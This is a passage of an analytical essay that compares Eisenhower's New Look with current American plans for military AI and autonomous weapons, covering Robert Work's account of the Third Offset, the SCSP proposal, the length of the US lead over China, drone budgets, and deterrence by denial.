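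The short version also shifted the emphasis from punishment to denial. Treating tactical nuclear weapons as the main element makes the New Look resemble the precision weapons of the 1980s, which were also meant to break up an attack. Work mentioned massive retaliation when he spoke to Manea, but he described the First Offset mainly as a smaller army with battlefield atomic weapons.

Work's account still included allies, but no longer as the main suppliers of infantry. He told Eliason that the Third Offset was "extremely coalition friendly" because allies could avoid building large forces they could not afford. A small country might contribute an algorithm or, like Sweden, its expertise in underwater drones. Work did not dwell on Eisenhower's trouble getting allies' permission to use nuclear weapons from their soil. The Navalist adds that the prospect of nuclear war in Europe seemed to frighten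 the allies more than the Soviet Union did.

The largest omission is the dispute over whether the nuclear deterrent was credible. Work said that the nuclear arsenal provided a credible deterrent "without question" until the Soviet Union caught up, but NSC 162/2 had anticipated the credibility problem in 1953, and Ridgway was pressing the issue by 1955. The Navalist estimates that the First Offset worked for about seven years, whereas Work described it as lasting for decades. In his interview with Manea, he skipped from Eisenhower to the 1970s with the words "Fast-forward twenty years".

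The twenty years Work skipped include flexible response, under which Kennedy added conventional forces instead of looking for a new technology to replace soldiers. Once that episode is included, the history no longer shows that another offset is needed when one fades. Work also repeated the figure of 175 Soviet divisions without mentioning McNamara's later finding that many of them were undermanned.

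His evidence that the First Offset worked was that Soviet planners redesigned their invasion plan to get behind NATO's lines before NATO could use nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that they took the weapons seriously, but it does not show that they would have invaded without them. They also developed the new plan mostly after Eisenhower had left office. Gentile and colleagues point out that no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested either of the earlier offsets, so the Third Offset rested on "an understanding of history that cannot be proven".

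### A useful myth

Gentile and colleagues still do not fault Work for his version of the history. They relied heavily on interviews with the people involved, because most of the documents were scattered over hard drives and servers. One interviewee, Stephanie O'Sullivan, then the second-ranking official in American intelligence, said that Work "wanted to inspire people and give them permission to think outside the lines". In their account, the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped him do this. They cite the historian Michael Howard's observation that armies use stories about a unit's past to hold it together, and they consider the accuracy of Work's version "beside the point".

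The argument for a simple story is that Work was trying to change a large institution. Many senior officers thought the Third Offset repeated ideas from the 1990s, such as the "Revolution in Military Affairs", and some planned to wait until Work left. The services feared that paying for new technology would cost them brigades, squadrons and ships. One of Work's aides estimated that only about a third of the working group Work set up believed in the project at first. Four years later, the 2018 *National Defense Strategy* named China and Russia as the main concern and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Former officials told the RAND researchers that the strategy would have looked different without the Third Offset.

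Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that those officials were judging their own work. The researchers found no direct proof of the link, and they note that the short-lived programme produced nothing that offset Chinese or Russian capabilities. Even if Work did change minds, it is hard to attribute this to his version of the 1950s in particular. He was the Pentagon's second-ranking official, and Russia had annexed Crimea two months before he took office, so his rank or the annexation may have persuaded people instead.

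Critics outside the Pentagon cared more about the story's purpose. In *The third offset strategy* (2017), Korb and Evans called the label a misleading slogan. They compared the new effort with the earlier offsets, which had answered massive Soviet conventional forces, and concluded that the United States did not need an offset to stay ahead in the 2010s. They considered the Third Offset an excuse to raise defence spending. The Lexington Institute's *Is The Third Offset Just A Cover For Shrinking The Military?* makes the opposite accusation, that the Obama administration was using technology to hide that it was spending too little and cutting the forces.

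The Lexington Institute's charge fits the 1950s better than it fits Work's intentions. Eisenhower openly used new weapons to justify a smaller army, whereas Work said that cutting forces was the last thing he wanted. Korb and Evans make a stronger point about the slogan. Calling the programme the third of its kind implied that the first two had succeeded and that the United States again faced a superior opponent, and Work needed to argue for both claims.

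Work also came to doubt the name. He told the RAND researchers that he might have done better to keep Hagel's duller title, the Defense Innovation Initiative, because it would have provoked fewer "antibodies" inside the Pentagon.

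## Does the precedent hold for military AI?

Supporters of a new offset strategy still cite the New Look as a success worth repeating. The comparison is strongest on credibility, because a president could use autonomous weapons in small conflicts where nobody would believe a nuclear threat. The American lead is its weakest point, since rivals can match the best AI models within months and several already mass-produce cheap drones.

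### The case for another offset

Ylli Bajraktari worked for Robert Work at the Pentagon during the Third Offset. He now runs the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025), he gave the New Look as his first example of an offset. He argued that if the United States cannot match China "ship-for-ship", it can field large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, and China will have to spend heavily to protect its expensive ships and bases. He thinks the Third Offset picked the right technologies and that the remaining task is to field them at scale.

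Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) set out the SCSP's full proposal in *Offset-X Evolved*. They reject military superiority over every rival as too expensive and a retreat from world leadership as too risky. They say an offset, like its "successful Cold War predecessors", would avoid an "all-exhausting commitment of resources", which is close to Eisenhower's argument. They want to combine sensors, AI that interprets the sensor data, and swarms of low-cost machines that act on it. They also ask for an innovation fund of at least 1 per cent of the defence budget, or roughly $11 billion a year at current levels.

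The proposal includes a fictional 2027 war over Taiwan, which the United States loses partly because China has autonomous swarms of its own. In the opening letter, Schmidt and Bajraktari concede that many new technologies "no longer bestow lengthy or enduring advantages". This weakens the comparison with the New Look, which depended on a lead that took the Soviet Union years to close.

| | New Look | AI and autonomous weapons |
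|---|---|---|
| American lead | 4 years to the first Soviet bomb, about 25 to equal numbers of long-range missiles | 3 to 12 months in the best AI models, none in cheap drones |
| Who makes the technology | Governments, in secret | Mostly private companies |
| Effect on the budget | Spending fell by 18 per cent in three years | The Pentagon asked for a large increase |
| Main type of deterrence | Punishment | Denial |
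| Likeliest way to fail | The opponent stops believing the threat | The opponent copies or counters the weapons |

### How long would the lead last?

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but did not match the American number of intercontinental missiles until about 1970. Scharre (2026), a researcher at CNAS, argues in the Foreign Affairs article *Losing the War of the Future* that the United States cannot expect a similarly long lead from AI. He estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by "only a few months". Chinese companies keep up partly through distillation, or training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one.

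Other estimates vary, partly because they measure different things. Scharre cites the research group Epoch AI, which found in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were three months behind the best models overall. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the United States was six to 12 months ahead of China. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he added that the latest government evaluation found the lead growing by a few months.

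These figures are comparable to the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs, since both measure how soon a rival could make the technology. The 25 years measure how long the Soviet Union took to match the American quantity. For AI, the equivalent quantities would be the number of weapons in service and the computing power available to run the models.

The United States is behind in drones. Scharre reports that Ukraine makes four million a year while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, and that Russia has built tens of thousands of attack drones to Iranian designs. To catch up, the Pentagon plans to spend more than $1 billion on 340,000 small drones by 2027.

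The United States is ahead in computing power because American and allied companies control key steps in making advanced chips. Scharre thinks that tighter export controls, a crackdown on distillation and limits on releasing the strongest models could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. But in January 2026 the Trump administration approved the sale of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China, although none had arrived by April.

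A short lead helps only a military that can act on it in time. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) states that American defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. At that pace, a rival a year behind in AI models could still field the resulting weapons first. Software can move faster, and in January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that set up a board to meet monthly and waive internal rules that slow adoption. The strategy also gave officials seven days to justify refusing a request for data.

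Scharre considers adoption more important than invention. He notes that Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States after it put the air force in charge of naval aviation. He also cites the scholar Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 had weapons less than three years apart on average. If Scharre is right, the United States could still gain an advantage by organising itself better than China. That would be closer to Work's idea of an offset than to Eisenhower's, which relied on having far more of a weapon than the other side.

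### State secrets and commercial products

In the 1950s, the US government owned every American warhead. Soviet spies stole designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and enrichment plants before it could use them. By contrast, private companies develop most AI and sell it around the world, so a rival can buy much of it or learn from it directly.

Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, saw reason to doubt that AI would be a lasting American advantage. Chinese firms had access to the same commercial technology, and a self-driving truck promised far larger rewards to a car company than to a defence contractor. He also warned that a country can undermine its own lead. Britain's launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 made every older battleship obsolete, including those in its own large fleet, and gave Germany some hope of catching up.

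Hasik's doubt has held up fairly well. American companies still make the best models eight years later, but they have kept their lead by renewing it, and it is small at any given moment. The Chinese company DJI dominates the commercial market for small drones, and the US military pays far more for American-made drones that often contain Chinese parts. Hasik's own suggestions have been slower to arrive. He thought lasers might be a simpler way to cancel an enemy's advantage in missiles, though he noted that engineers had been promising them for about 50 years. Michael told the senators in May 2026 that lasers were now an engineering problem and that the main demonstration would come in the summer of 2028.

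Private ownership also limits what the American government can do. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model allowed on the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over the company's restrictions on military use. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and signed agreements with several competitors, including OpenAI and Google. The White House later overruled the Pentagon for a contract with the National Security Agency. Eisenhower had to win over his generals and allies, but no company could set conditions on how he used nuclear weapons.

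### Would it save money?

Unlike Eisenhower, the Pentagon has added its new weapons to the budget rather than using them to cut it. In 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly. Scharre reports that it delivered only hundreds of them.

The Trump administration replaced Replicator with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to about $55 billion in fiscal 2027. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), most of the money was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. That portion was part of a $350 billion package on top of the ordinary defence budget.

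Congress had not approved the package by 19 November 2026:

- **Spending bills:** None of the bills in Congress included the reconciliation money, as Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported in August. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* lists $1 billion for the group.
- **Reconciliation:** House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion, according to Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*. The Senate did not vote on a plan before the midterm elections, in which the Republicans lost control of Congress.
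- **Senate draft:** The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers the group an additional $3 billion. When the draft came out, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

The senators objected more to how the weapons were funded than to the weapons themselves. In their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they wrote that progress on drones depends on steady annual increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it. Novelly (2026) reports in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that another Senate committee proposed a new command for robot warfare under a four-star general.

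The appropriators also put their defence budget at 3.22 per cent of national output. The share was about 14 per cent when Eisenhower took office, so his fear that defence spending would ruin the economy applies much less today.

Cheap weapons change the cost of fighting, though not always in America's favour. During the war with Iran in 2026, American, Israeli and Gulf forces shot down some Iranian Shahed drones with Patriot missiles. Scharre puts the price of a Patriot at $4 million and a Shahed at $35,000, or perhaps only $7,000, so each Patriot cost at least 100 times as much as its target. The Merops, a new American interceptor, costs about $15,000, which is less than half the higher estimate for a Shahed but about twice the lower one.

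These ratios leave out the value of what the interceptor protects. An Iranian attack destroyed an American radar plane worth $300 million, and a $4 million missile that prevented the loss would have been a bargain. Price matters more as a war goes on and stocks run down. The United States used about half its Patriots against Iran, and Scharre expects replacing them to take years. Cheap drones gave Iran a way to wear down a much richer opponent, unlike the New Look, which gave the richer country a cheap alternative to soldiers.

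### Denial instead of punishment

Bajraktari describes the aim of the Third Offset as deterrence by denial. The United States would show that it could find and destroy an invading force before the invaders reached their objective. This threat, like that posed by the conventional forces Maxwell Taylor wanted, is more credible than massive retaliation because carrying it out does not automatically put American cities at risk.

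Governments have shown that they will use these technologies in limited wars. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, with help from the Maven Smart System, software that speeds up target selection. But using them does not guarantee success. By the count in Scharre's Foreign Affairs article, Iran still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, and the United States did not achieve its objectives. A war over Taiwan would involve two nuclear powers, so Eisenhower's doubt that such a war could stay limited still applies.

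When an adversary copies the technology, deterrence by denial suffers more than deterrence by punishment. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city even if the other side has one too, but a swarm of drones can stop an invasion only if the invader cannot jam it, shoot it down or overwhelm it with a larger swarm.

The technology might still help the defender after a rival copies it. Lyons and colleagues call the modern battlefield "largely defensive dominant", and Scharre writes that constant drone surveillance in Ukraine has made it hard for either side to mass its forces. If drones favour the defender, Taiwan could gain from them even if China had just as many.

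Unlike Taiwan, the United States would have to move its forces across the Pacific to help. Those forces depend on ports, airbases, aircraft carriers and large supply depots, all of which make good targets. Hasik warned that if autonomous precision weapons became generally available, "it could be the Chinese who wind up offsetting the Americans". Much therefore depends on how many weapons Taiwan and other nearby allies have in place before a war starts. Eisenhower's plan relied on allies in much the same way.

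### Fewer soldiers and more machines

In *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Ferguson draws a warning from the 1950s. He sees the same logic in Replicator as in Eisenhower's reforms, because both were meant to make up for inferior numbers with technology. He argues that nuclear superiority was "useful in diplomacy but useless on the battlefield", and that it neither prevented small wars nor helped to win them.

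Ferguson fears a repeat because Western armed forces are shrinking while they invest in drones. The United States had 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, its smallest force since 1940, and the British Army has fallen from 109,600 soldiers to 76,950 since 2000. If an enemy learns to defeat the drones, there may be too few soldiers to take over. He objects to using autonomous weapons as a reason to keep fewer troops, not to the weapons themselves. He also expects machines to make wars easier to start and harder to end, which resembles the charge that flexible response made it easier for the United States to enter the Vietnam War.

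The parallel is weaker because the forces shrank for different reasons. Eisenhower cut the Army by choice, whereas American forces have shrunk since then mainly because the Cold War and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan ended, and more recently because too few people enlisted. The services missed their 2023 recruiting goals by a combined 41,000, and the Army raised its goal again for 2025. The machines are therefore filling a gap that opened mostly for reasons other than a decision to rely on them, but the danger is the same if they fail. The war in Ukraine supports Ferguson's main point, since drones now cause most Russian casualties there but both armies still need many soldiers to hold ground.

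One reply to Ferguson is that AI is a general tool, useful at every level of conflict, so it would not leave the gap that nuclear weapons did. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy covers combat, intelligence and everyday administration, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators he wanted AI at "every potential echelon". Staff at one Army headquarters used it to write operational orders in about six weeks instead of nine to 12 months. In Iran it helped choose targets for ordinary aircraft. Used like this, AI strengthens existing forces instead of replacing them, which makes it closer to flexible response than to the New Look.

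Officials in 1953 also hoped to treat nuclear weapons as a general tool, but most uses of AI carry far less risk than the risks that deterred presidents from using those weapons. The limits on AI are more practical. Faster planning cannot hold a town or replace interceptors that have been fired, and the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the US military can soon build AI into physical autonomous systems at scale.

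When the military uses a tool at every level, a failure of that tool can affect all of them. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin pointed out that all the services were using the company's models and had about two months left to remove them. Michael said in a television interview that May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".
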